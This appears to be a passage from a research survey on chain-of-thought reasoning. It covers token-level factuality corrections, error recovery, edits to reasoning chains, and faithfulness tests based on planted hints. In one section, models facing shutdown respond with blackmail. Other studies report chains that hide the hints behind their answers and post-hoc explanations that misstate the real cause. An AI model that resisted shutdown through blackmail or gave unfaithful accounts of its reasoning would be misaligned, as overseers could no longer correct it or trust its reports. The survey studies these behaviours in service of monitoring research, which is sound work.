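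DoLa and contrastive decoding cannot change a token in the first row, because the usual plausibility mask removes every alternative to it. Greedy decoding alone would have chosen different tokens from those in the last row. The best opportunities for these methods are therefore in the middle row, which holds about a third of the cliff tokens in Qwen3-8B and a quarter in Llama-3.1-8B. The share of near-certain cliff tokens also grew with model size in both families, which would leave less for these methods to correct in larger models.

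A cliff token need not be false, either. In one Qwen3-4B solution to a competition problem, the chance of success fell from 69 to 34 percent at one token and later from 44 to 16 percent at another. Neither token was the calculation error a reader would have marked, so a method that looked only for false statements could miss both. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic, and the chance of success rose to 80 percent. Across all seven models, 32 percent of chains with at least one cliff token still ended with the right answer.

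### A model with errors and recovery

Recovery changes the calculation. Suppose a chain is either on track or off track. Let e be the chance that a chain on track goes wrong at the next step, and r the chance that a chain off track returns. In the Microsoft example, writing "Seattle" takes the chain off track, and remembering Albuquerque a few steps later brings it back. If x_t is the share of chains on track after step t, then

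x_{t+1} = (1 − e) · x_t + r · (1 − x_t)

In the long run, as many chains leave the track as return to it, so e · x = r · (1 − x). Solving for x gives

x = r / (e + r)

The rates below are invented to illustrate the formula, with all chains starting on track.

| Error rate e | Recovery rate r | On track after 50 steps | On track in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 36% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 61% | 0% |
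| 0.02 | 0.20 | 91% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 91% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 84% | 83% |

Without recovery, halving the error rate adds 25 percentage points to the share of chains on track after 50 steps. With a recovery rate of 0.20, it adds only 4, because the model would have repaired most of the errors itself. If the correction also cuts the recovery rate to 0.05, fewer chains are on track than with no correction. In the long run, the share depends only on the ratio of the recovery rate to the error rate, so a correction helps only if it cuts the error rate by a larger proportion than it cuts the recovery rate.

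In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula for a model that repeatedly revises a complete answer. Here e is the chance that a right answer becomes wrong in one round of revision, and r is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. They estimated both rates from a single round, then predicted accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results across eight models and eight sets of questions.

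The equation fits that task especially well because the model had access to only its latest answer in each round. In a chain of thought, the model has access to all its earlier steps, and an error may become harder to reverse as more steps build on it. Yang and colleagues say their theory does not cover long chains.

Some errors may also become permanent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third state from which a run cannot return. In its illustration, a run has a 3 percent chance of an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent. Raising the recovery rate from 0 to 25 percent increases the share of runs that have not permanently failed after 100 steps from about 10 to 60 percent.

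These rates are also invented, but Wang and colleagues examined real failures too. They had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 percent of those, no agent acted on it. Having the right information in the text is therefore not enough to ensure recovery. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover.

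### Suppressing doubt with VERS

A factuality correction could make a model less likely to check its earlier steps, and so less likely to recover from an error. For example, DoLa's repetition penalty lowers the score of "Wait" once the word has appeared, although a long chain of reasoning may need it several times. USteer increases the model's confidence in the token it already ranks highest, which could make it harder for the model to revise a wrong step.

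The most relevant evidence comes from methods that deliberately suppress doubt to shorten reasoning. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered the activations of Qwen3 reasoning models. One model described the activation at the end of a paragraph in words, including what was likely to come next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with an ordinary continuation of the solution, and another model converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations. The difference between these two activations was the steering vector.

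Vitenko first tested single edits at 200 points just before a paragraph that began with "Wait". Without an edit, 96.5 percent of new continuations started the next paragraph with doubt. Adding a vector a quarter as long as the activation lowered this to 74.2 percent, while a random vector of the same length left it at 94.1 percent. At greater strengths, even the control edits suppressed doubt, so a strong factuality vector might do so unintentionally.

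Random vectors had a less consistent effect when Vitenko added them throughout a chain, even if they were as long as the activation itself. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the effect of three such vectors ranged from 5 percent more doubt paragraphs to 33 percent fewer. None of them lowered accuracy.

The VERS vector, an average of 35 edits, removed far more doubt. On GSM8K questions that the smallest model reliably solved, it removed 90 percent of doubt paragraphs and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. On MATH-500, it removed 89 percent and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Accuracy did not fall on the easiest MATH-500 level, but it fell by 8.2 points on the hardest. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in models from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters.

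These losses are much smaller than one would expect if every expression of doubt were equally useful. When e is 0.02, cutting r by 90 percent, from 0.20 to 0.02, would lower the long-run share of chains on track from 91 to 50 percent. Most doubt evidently does not lead to recovery. In 1,000 chains from the smallest model, only 1.8 percent of doubt episodes turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another 41 percent began and ended with a right answer, and most of the rest began and ended with a wrong one.

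Adding doubt did not help either. When Vitenko reversed the vector at a low strength, the number of doubt paragraphs nearly doubled, but accuracy changed by −0.6 points (95 percent confidence interval, −3.5 to +2.3).

Accuracy may have fallen more on hard problems because VERS removed useful checks, but steering also did other damage. At full strength, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37 percent of its competition solutions. Vitenko did not separate the two causes, so the drop in accuracy does not directly measure how much the models lost their ability to recover from errors.

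In an experiment that came closer to isolating recovery from mistakes, Vitenko let the model reason until it had given the same answer at four paragraph breaks in a row. Stopping the reasoning there and having the model write its answer lowered accuracy by 3.9 points compared with letting it continue, so the later reasoning was still correcting some mistakes. Steering that later reasoning with VERS made it 75 percent shorter but changed accuracy by only −0.3 points, with a wide confidence interval of −3.2 to +2.7. This suggests that a model can do much less checking and still keep most of its ability to recover.

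### Removing repeated checks with DoubtLess

Contrastive decoding can also shorten reasoning. In Luo and Chen's *DoubtLess* (2026), a small model reads the large model's chain twice at every step, once with an instruction to be brief and once with an instruction to double-check everything. The new logit is

u'(w) = u(w) + α · (u_brief(w) − u_verbose(w))

where u is the large model's logit and α, here the strength of the contrast, is 5. The method considers only tokens that the large model already finds plausible.

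When Luo and Chen used Qwen3-0.6B to guide Qwen3-32B, reasoning on seven sets of mathematics, science and programming problems became 31 percent shorter. Accuracy fell from 70.8 to 69.9 percent, which they describe as unchanged. When they applied the same adjustments to randomly chosen plausible tokens instead, the length changed by only 1 percent, so disturbing the logits was not enough to shorten the reasoning.

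Words such as "Wait" and "But" remained at least as common per thousand tokens. The method mainly removed repeated checks after the model had found the answer. On the AIME 2025 competition, it cut about half of the reasoning after the right answer first appeared and about a fifth of the reasoning before it. Some useful checks remained. In one solution, a check restored a root the model had wrongly excluded, and that root became part of the final answer.

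That analysis covers only chains that ended correctly, so it cannot show whether DoubtLess removed checks that would have corrected the others. Judging by overall accuracy, DoubtLess seems to have removed few such checks at the chosen strength. On AIME 2025, it did not lower accuracy at that strength, but doubling the strength lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, or 7 of 90 attempts. Simply blocking hesitation words lowered it by 14.4 points.

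### When lost doubt costs recovery

VERS and DoubtLess together imply that removing doubt makes a model less likely to recover from errors only when the missing checks would have found one. VERS adds the same vector at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, whether or not the next check is useful. DoubtLess recalculates its contrast at each token and acts mostly after an answer has appeared. This difference may explain why DoubtLess preserved accuracy better on competition problems, although the two studies used different models and the competitions contain few problems.

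Many errors are also harmless even when the model never writes an explicit "Wait" to correct them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 chains that contained a reasoning error but reached the right answer. Only two lacked a valid argument for that answer. In the other 22, the model had repaired the error or the argument did not depend on it.

Counting hesitation words is therefore a poor way to estimate r. Neither Vitenko nor Luo and Chen tested a factuality correction, so their results show how one could do harm but don't show that DoLa or USteer does. A better test would apply Ko and colleagues' method to chains written with and without a correction. Sudden falls in the chance of success would indicate how often chains go off track, and rises like the one from 16 to 80 percent after "But wait" would indicate how often they return.

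## Does the model act on a correction placed in its reasoning?

A correction can stop an error from spreading only if the model uses the correction in its later reasoning. To test this, researchers edit a reasoning chain and check whether the model's subsequent reasoning, answer or action changes. These experiments provide only indirect evidence about token-level correction. They replace claims, sentences or whole chains, whereas a method such as DoLa acts on one token at a time as the model writes.

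### Corrections that a model accepts without fixing its answer

In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested corrections on questions about internet protocols. They built the questions from Requests for Comments (RFCs), the documents that define these protocols, so they could check every claim against a known source. Some questions were sound, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept answering them wrongly. Others contained three false facts that the model failed to correct.

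One of the sound questions asks which document RFC 3866 made obsolete. DeepSeek-R1 incorrectly recalled that RFC 3866 was about email headers, when it is about language tags in a directory protocol, and concluded that the RFC had made nothing obsolete.

For the editing experiment, Lu and colleagues took 40 chains that contained false claims. OpenAI's o3 found the first false sentence in each chain and wrote a correction in the chain's own tone, with words such as "Hmm". The researchers made three versions of each chain, inserting the correction before, at or after the false sentence, and discarded everything that followed. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 continued from there, and human reviewers judged the results.

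The model adopted 71.83 percent of the edits, but the wrong outcome was reversed in only 22.5 percent of cases. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reversal rate is wide, from about 12 to 38 percent, because there were only 40 separate chains. The earliest edits changed the later reasoning most.

Lu and colleagues use the term "chain disloyalty" for reasoning that stays on its wrong path even after the error is corrected at its source. In one of their examples, the model accepted the correction and dropped a false claim that depended on the error, but kept another and still answered wrongly. In a second example, it rejected the correction and then introduced new false claims. In a third, it accepted the correction, fixed another of its own mistakes and reached the right answer.

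The scoring may account for much of this apparent resistance. Reviewers counted an outcome as unchanged if the new answer contained any factual error. Chains with false claims averaged about seven, and each edit corrected one. Suppose the model accepted every edit, and each of the other six false claims had a 20 percent chance of leaving an error in the answer. Only 26 percent of the answers (0.8⁶) would then be free of errors.

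Some corrections also don't give the model enough information to reach the right answer. A model that accepts the right title for RFC 3866 still has to know which document that RFC replaced. The Microsoft example is easier because a model that has written "Albuquerque" probably knows which state the city is in and what that state's capital is.

### Does an edit fail because it is foreign to the model?

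Lu and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the model's tendency to agree with the prompt. They also say that the edit does not come from the model's own knowledge, so the model cannot use it to revise its other claims. If the second reason is right, it matters more for contrastive decoding with a second model than for DoLa, which draws on the model's own layers.

Their experiment cannot establish this, because it did not include corrections that the model had written itself. The 14-billion-parameter model had not written the original chains either, so both the false claims and the corrections were foreign to it. Foreign text can still affect the model's answer. When Lu and colleagues inserted false claims into 30 chains that had led to correct answers, the model sometimes dropped the claim and sometimes carried it through to the answer.

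The explanation would be more plausible if models could recognise text they didn't write. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four reasoning models that their chains might have been changed, and altered half of the chains. The models usually guessed only slightly better than chance, even in some tests where the second half of the chain was missing. No model was significantly better at spotting changes to its own chains than to other models' chains. In a separate test, the models were told that a change had occurred and had to find it. They located a paraphrased or missing step in only a few percent of cases on one set of questions, but did much better with an inserted step unrelated to the problem.

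These results are evidence against the idea that a model detects an edit and rejects it as text it did not write. Unfamiliar wording could still change a model's predictions without the model being able to report it. The 2026 study *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* points towards such an effect. Each model resumed its own chain after an edit, and changes of style alone could make recovery harder.

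### Sentences the model could have written itself

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compares on-policy with off-policy edits, which Lu and colleagues did not do. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the reasoning so far, and off-policy otherwise.

Macar and colleagues used a test in which a model reads a company's email and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences meant to deter this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in other contexts. For the on-policy version, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

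The three kinds of off-policy sentence had effects near zero on the rate of blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The results were similar when the insertions came at random points in the chain, and in a second scenario in which the model might expose someone's misconduct.

Macar and colleagues also compared the text just before and after each insertion to see whether the model ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it without changing its plan, or changed its plan. The table omits the second category.

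| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
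| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, a handwritten sentence shifted the plan 64.7 percent of the time, almost as often as a resampled one (67.4 percent), but it hardly affected the final decision. An edit can therefore change the next few words without changing the outcome, much as Lu and colleagues found with accepted corrections.

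A plan shift does not necessarily make the outcome better. In one chain, for example, the model was considering how to use the executive's passcode when Macar and colleagues inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then turned to exposing the affair.

The resampled sentences may also have worked because they were more specific. One chain speculated that the executive's lover might have the passcode, and the resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative." This refers directly to the idea just before it, whereas the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could apply to anything. The experiment does not separate the effect of a sentence being relevant to the preceding idea from the effect of it being one the model was likely to write.

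On mathematics problems, the pattern partly reversed. The model ignored 32.3 percent of the resampled sentences but only 9.2 percent of the handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Another possible explanation is that expressions of doubt are often routine in mathematics solutions, as in Vitenko's chains, where few episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one. The resampled sentences still had the highest average effect, 3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5 compared with 3.49 for handwritten ones, so the model changed course further when it did respond to them. These scores measure changes in the nearby text, not in the final answers.

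Off-policy edits are therefore not always weak. A model may act on an off-policy correction to a calculation more readily than on an off-policy objection to a plan. Neither test used factual corrections, such as replacing "Seattle" with "Albuquerque", and a model could respond to these as it does to either kind of edit.

Macar and colleagues also found that models often restore an idea after an experimenter removes it, so they resampled until the idea stopped coming back. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four attempts and had little effect on the decision. Important planning sentences were harder to remove, and removing them had large effects. If "Seattle" came back in the same way, a single replacement would not be enough. A decoder that stays on throughout the chain can intervene each time the wrong city returns.

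### Editing a fact after the plan is written

Two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether editing a model's reasoning changes what it does. In the first, *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), an agent had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. Background events kept switching files between locked and unlocked, and the agent was told only which file had changed, so it had to work out the current state from the history.

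Mouseli and Moayedi took finished reasoning chains from two Qwen models and edited only the explicit statements about one file's lock, changing "locked" to "unlocked" or the reverse. The model then chose its next command. The edit changed whether the model moved the file in only one case across both models.

Editing "locked" to "unlocked" did raise the log-probability of moving the file by 4.2 in Qwen3-8B, which multiplies the probability by about 67. But the average log-probability had been near −29, so the move remained extremely unlikely. As a control, Mouseli and Moayedi put the original lock words in capital letters, which had almost no effect.

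The edited chains still contained the plans the model had based on the old facts. In one, the edit produced the line "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)", which was followed by the conclusion that another file was the only unlocked one. The agent acted on this conclusion and left alpha.log alone. The edit also missed some statements of the old fact, such as those referring to the file as "it".

When Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the whole chain of reasoning instead, the action did change. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and had the model reason about each. When given the reasoning from the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and the newer Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. Neither model moved the locked file when given the reasoning it had written for the locked version. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning the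 same changed whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs.

The models evidently acted on the conclusion and plan more than on the stated fact. In a further test that supports this, Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B an accurate table of every lock instead of a chain of reasoning. The table helped, but much less than the model's own reasoning did. The model broke the rule in 32 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with 49 percent without the table and 6 percent with its own reasoning.

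Even replacing all of the reasoning did not always work. In another set of pairs, the lock changed once after the opening, so the model had to update the original fact. Replacing the reasoning raised the number of pairs in which Qwen3-8B moved the locked file from 4 to 39 of 122, but for Qwen3.5-9B the number rose only from 7 to 12 of 303.

### Replacing a robot's reasoning at every step

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, writes a few sentences of reasoning, performs ten movements and then repeats. The edits replaced the names of objects. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". Trinh and colleagues applied the edits to the instruction, the reasoning or both, with 600 trials for each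 condition.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | The same, with object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The wrong instruction cut success by 85.8 points. Supplying the right reasoning recovered 47.8 of those points (95 percent confidence interval, 31.7 to 63.8), and success rose on all ten tasks, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. Before the trial, Trinh and colleagues predicted that success would come within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but it remained 38.0 points below.

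This is much stronger evidence that a correction works than the single changed move in the agent experiment, but the correction was also much larger. Trinh and colleagues replaced all the reasoning, including the final instruction to act, before every set of movements. The model had also written the replacement text, from the correct instruction and the current image, so the wording was plausible and the plan matched the facts.

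The size of the effect also depends on the task. All ten tasks took place in the same scene, so the camera image alone could not show what the robot should do. Earlier tests included three other sets of tasks, in which the goal depended less on the text because the scene or the usual action helped determine it. Replacing object names in the reasoning lowered success by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on those sets, compared with 19.3 points on the set where only the text determined the goal.

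The robot also ignored some corrections it couldn't carry out. Trinh and colleagues examined a small sample of five recorded attempts to turn on the stove after a change to the reasoning. In three, the new name referred to something absent from the scene, such as a basket, and the robot still turned on the stove. In the other two, the name referred to the cream cheese, which was there, and the robot acted on the cream cheese instead.

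The repair may have worked because it removed wrong reasoning or because it supplied correct reasoning, and the experiment had no condition with empty reasoning to separate the two. Inserting the text also repeated the markers around the reasoning, which may have affected the size of the result. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier robot experiment in which the instruction was correct and people corrected the model's own mistakes. Rewriting the reasoning once per trial raised success on the hardest tasks from 32 to 80 percent.

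The results of the agent and robot experiments are consistent if the action follows the plan. Suppose a chain has already run from Seattle to Washington to Olympia. Changing only "Seattle" to "Albuquerque" leaves the last two steps in place, and the model may copy "Olympia". If a decoder writes "Albuquerque" before those steps exist, the model can build a different plan from it. The failed edit to the agent's finished reasoning is therefore weak evidence of what DoLa would do at the first wrong token, but better evidence of what a late correction would do.

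### Are decoding corrections on-policy?

If text that a model could have written itself is more effective, the effect of a correction depends heavily on whether the new token fits that description. It probably does, because the usual plausibility mask only allows replacements with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. The model then continues from the new token, so the following words can adapt to it, unlike the words in a sentence that an experimenter pastes in.

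But the mask applies at each token separately. Li and colleagues defined the contrast itself for a whole continuation, while nothing in the mask limits how unlikely the continuation can become as the changes add up. The probability of a chain is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Dividing each of those probabilities by that of the top token at the same position gives

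R = ∏ p(wₜ) / p(topₜ) ≥ 0.1ᵏ

where wₜ is the token written at position t, and k is the number of positions at which it was not the top choice. With one such token, R is at least 0.1. With ten, the mask guarantees only that R is at least one in ten billion.

A correction makes a chain off-policy if it picks less likely tokens much more often than ordinary sampling does. A small R is not enough, because ordinary sampling also picks some less likely tokens. Suppose a chain has 50 positions where the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and every other position has a single token with probability 1. Both tokens pass the mask. Ordinary sampling picks the less likely one 10 times on average, and at least 12 times in 29 percent of chains. If a correction picks it 12 times, the chain looks like an ordinary sample.

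Now suppose the correction picks the less likely token 25 times. The model would make any one of these choices a fifth of the time, but ordinary sampling would produce 25 or more of them in only about two chains in a million. A particular chain with 25 less likely tokens is also about a billion times less probable than one with 10, because each of the 15 extra choices divides the probability by four.

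The concern about corrections is that they could make a chain much less probable than the model's ordinary writing. Greedy decoding, by contrast, produces text that is more probable than a typical sample. It never picks the less likely token here, and only about one sampled chain in 70,000 would do the same.

Corrections may well change this many tokens. The adapter in Sun's comparison changed 15 percent of tokens, which would be about 45 changes in a chain of 300. DoLa may change fewer, and its output should stay close to the model's own text if the early predictions are as uniform as Yu and colleagues found. Activation steering is harder to judge because ITI and USteer do not apply this mask.

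Chang and colleagues argue that contrastive decoding imitates a huge, hypothetical model. If so, its output is meant to resemble a different model's text, which is another reason to doubt that it is on-policy. Sentences from other models had little effect on the decisions that Macar and colleagues studied. The comparison is loose, because the hypothetical model belongs to the same family as the large model and the mask still limits the output to tokens that are plausible under the large model.

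Scoring corrected chains with the correction switched off would show how unusual they are for the original model. *Projected Distillation* (2026) uses a similar measure in training, based on how much less probability a model assigns to a correction than to its own attempt. In one case, a short reference solution scored as more likely than a long attempt, mainly because it was shorter. A test of DoLa should therefore compare the average log-probability per token in chains of similar length, written for the same questions and sampled at the same temperature.

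Probability alone would not settle the matter, though. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent choose sentences with access to the model's log-probabilities, and these were still less effective than resampled ones. The decisive measurement is how the model continues. In the Microsoft example, an experimenter could compare four openings that all end with "Albuquerque":

- one that the model wrote with DoLa running throughout;
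- one that the model wrote without any correction, chosen because it happened to name the right city;
- an uncorrected chain in which only the city had changed from "Seattle";
- an uncorrected chain with a handwritten correction added.

With DoLa off, the model would then continue each opening 100 times, and the experimenter would count how often it answered Santa Fe. If the first opening led to that answer as often as the second, the correction would be on-policy in the sense that matters here. If the first led to it less often than the third, the likely cause would be the many small changes before the city, and a method that changed fewer tokens should do better.

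## How can one test whether an answer depends on the written steps?

Researchers test whether an answer depends on the written steps by changing the steps and checking whether the answer changes. A faithful chain must also include everything that decided the answer, and researchers usually test this by planting a misleading hint in the prompt and checking whether the chain mentions it.

### Changing the chain

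*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents several tests that alter the written steps. The researchers had a 175-billion-parameter assistant model write 100 chains of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks.

In one test, each chain was cut after every sentence, and the model was asked for the answer at that point. Suppose the Microsoft chain runs from Albuquerque to New Mexico to Santa Fe, with one sentence for each. If the model answers Santa Fe with no chain at all, it did not need the text. If it answers Olympia with no chain but Santa Fe after the first sentence, the mention of Albuquerque changed the answer, and the model worked out the remaining steps without writing them down.

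Lanham and colleagues plotted how often a reasoning chain cut short gave the same answer as the full chain, and used the area above the curve as a score. A score of 0 means the rest of the chain never changed the answer. The score was 0.44 on AQuA, where the chain changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time, but only 0.02 on an easy set of school science questions.

A chain can also change answers without making them much more accurate. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, had the second-highest score, 0.26, but writing a chain raised accuracy by only 1 point. A token-level correction that leaves accuracy unchanged could therefore still change how much the answers depend on the chain.

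In another test, a language model rewrote one sentence of the chain to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. In one AQuA problem, 30 percent of a population own a television, and 24 percent of those own at least four. When the language model changed the 24 to 20, the assistant calculated 6 percent instead of 7.2. Since 6 was not among the options, it picked another wrong answer, 4.67.

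Scores were higher for inserted mistakes than for cuts on all eight tasks. A model may follow a wrong step even if it doesn't need that step to answer. For example, it could answer Santa Fe with no chain but Olympia after reading "Seattle". Random sampling may also explain part of the difference, because the model writes a new ending for each chain in the inserted-mistake test.

If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, the model may have ignored the written steps or corrected the mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserted a mistake into one step of Gemma-2-9B's own correct reasoning chains and had the model continue from there. The mistake led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K, 22.3 percent on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Mistakes led to wrong answers more often on tasks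 where the model was less accurate to begin with.

The effect on the answer also depends on the kind of mistake. On the multi-step arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5 percent of the time, while verbal edits, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer, did so less than 25 percent of the time.

Among the chains that still ended correctly, ignored mistakes were hard to distinguish from repaired ones. The share that a judge model labelled as ignored ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 percent, depending on its instructions. The distinction matters because if a model writes "wait, it was Albuquerque" and then relies on that correction, its answer does depend on the chain.

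Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole chains with strings of dots, to check whether the extra tokens helped by giving the model more computation. The dots did not improve accuracy on any task. If the model answers Santa Fe as often after dots as after its own chain, it did not need the chain's content. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because strings of dots are also unlike the text a model normally reads.

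### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. They added misleading features to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and found that these changed models' answers but weren't mentioned in the chains. In the Microsoft example, the experimenter could offer four capitals and add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Olympia. If the model switches from Santa Fe to Olympia and argues from Seattle without mentioning the professor, its chain has left out the hint that changed its answer.

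Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models in 2025. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains that omitted it were longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. However, the questions were easy enough to answer without a chain, and Anthropic notes that on harder tasks, models might find it difficult to leave out what they relied on.

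Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, asked 12 open reasoning models 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. Across 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the share of responses that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for one model to 89.9 percent for another.

Such rates depend on how one measures them. Three ways of classifying Young's cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rate also depends on which text counts as the chain. In a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of their thinking text and 28.6 percent of the answers shown to the user.

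Mentioning a hint does not prove that the model used it, either. Mehta (2025) found that requiring models to report hints made them report some that did not exist and made their answers less accurate.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests that a chain that omits some influences on the answer may still contain enough information for developers to monitor the model.

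### Can a chain be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete chains as unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small instruction-tuned models: when a hint changed the answer, at least 80 percent of the chains didn't mention it. Replacing those chains with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent in one. Those answers depended on the chain even though it didn't mention the hint.

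To measure how much of a hint's influence passes through the chain, Zaman and Srivastava combined prompts and chains from different runs. Let x be the original prompt and c its chain, let x_h be the prompt with the hint and c_h the chain written after it, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. For each question,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

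Suppose the probability of "Olympia" is 5 percent with the original prompt and chain. Adding the professor's opinion but keeping the Albuquerque chain raises it to 15 percent, a direct effect of 10 points. Using the original prompt with the Seattle chain raises it from 5 to 75 percent, an indirect effect of 70 points. In this invented case, most of the opinion's influence on the answer passes through the chain, even though the chain never mentions the professor.

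With the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma-3-4B on two of the sets, but smaller for Llama-3-8B on two.

This is good evidence that a silent chain can still affect the answer, but such a chain meets only one of the two requirements. A reader of the Seattle chain would learn why the model chose Olympia over Santa Fe, but not why it started from Seattle.

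Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains mentioned the hint. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, this was close to 90 percent with 16 chains. They take this as a sign that the model often compresses its account and leaves the hint out. But if each chain had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the figure for 16 chains would still be 89 percent (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and someone who read a single chain would usually see no mention of the hint.

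Extra samples made little difference with two less conspicuous hints. Zaman and Srivastava see this as evidence that those omissions are not due to chance alone, but a very low rate of mention per chain would produce the same pattern.

### Passing one test and failing the other

Results from 2023 also show that a method can meet one of the two requirements without meeting the other. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, compared an ordinary chain with two methods that divide a question into subquestions. In one, the model answers the subquestions within a single text. In the other, it answers each in a separate context, without access to the original question. All three methods ran on the same 1,200 questions.

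| Measure | Ordinary chain | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the text | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a misleading prompt | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Writing the subquestions in one text tripled the answers' sensitivity to inserted mistakes, which means they depended more on the written steps. But misleading prompts also did more harm than with an ordinary chain. The last row measures only how much the prompt influenced the answer, not whether the text mentioned that influence, so it is indirect evidence that the text omitted it.

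A chain can also name the decisive influence on an answer when the answer does not depend on the chain. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested Olympia and that it will therefore choose Olympia. If the experimenter replaces the chain with dots and the model still picks Olympia because the hint is still in the prompt, the answer did not depend on the written steps.

Asking the model afterwards is a poor substitute for either test. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted reasons into the thinking text of three reasoning models. In one case, while the model was listing the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, they inserted text about avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans. The expected name appeared in over 99 percent of ordinary lists, but only 8 to 26 percent after insertions of this kind.

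When Hao and colleagues asked why the name was missing, the models' explanations included the real cause, a reason inserted into their thinking text, only 1 to 18 percent of the time. Researchers should therefore test the chain itself instead of relying on the model's later explanation.

### Does the influence of a step fade along the chain?

A test that counts changed answers can miss an edit that only makes the model less sure. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured confidence instead. Their margin M is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the best wrong one, divided by a constant that makes different models comparable. They corrupt one step, delete everything after it, and calculate

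score = 100 × (M_clean − M_corrupt) / |M_clean|

Suppose the margin for "Santa Fe" is 4 with the full Microsoft chain. If the margin falls to 1 when the chain ends at "Seattle", the score is 75. If the margin rises to 6 instead, the score is −50, meaning the altered chain made the model more confident in the right answer.

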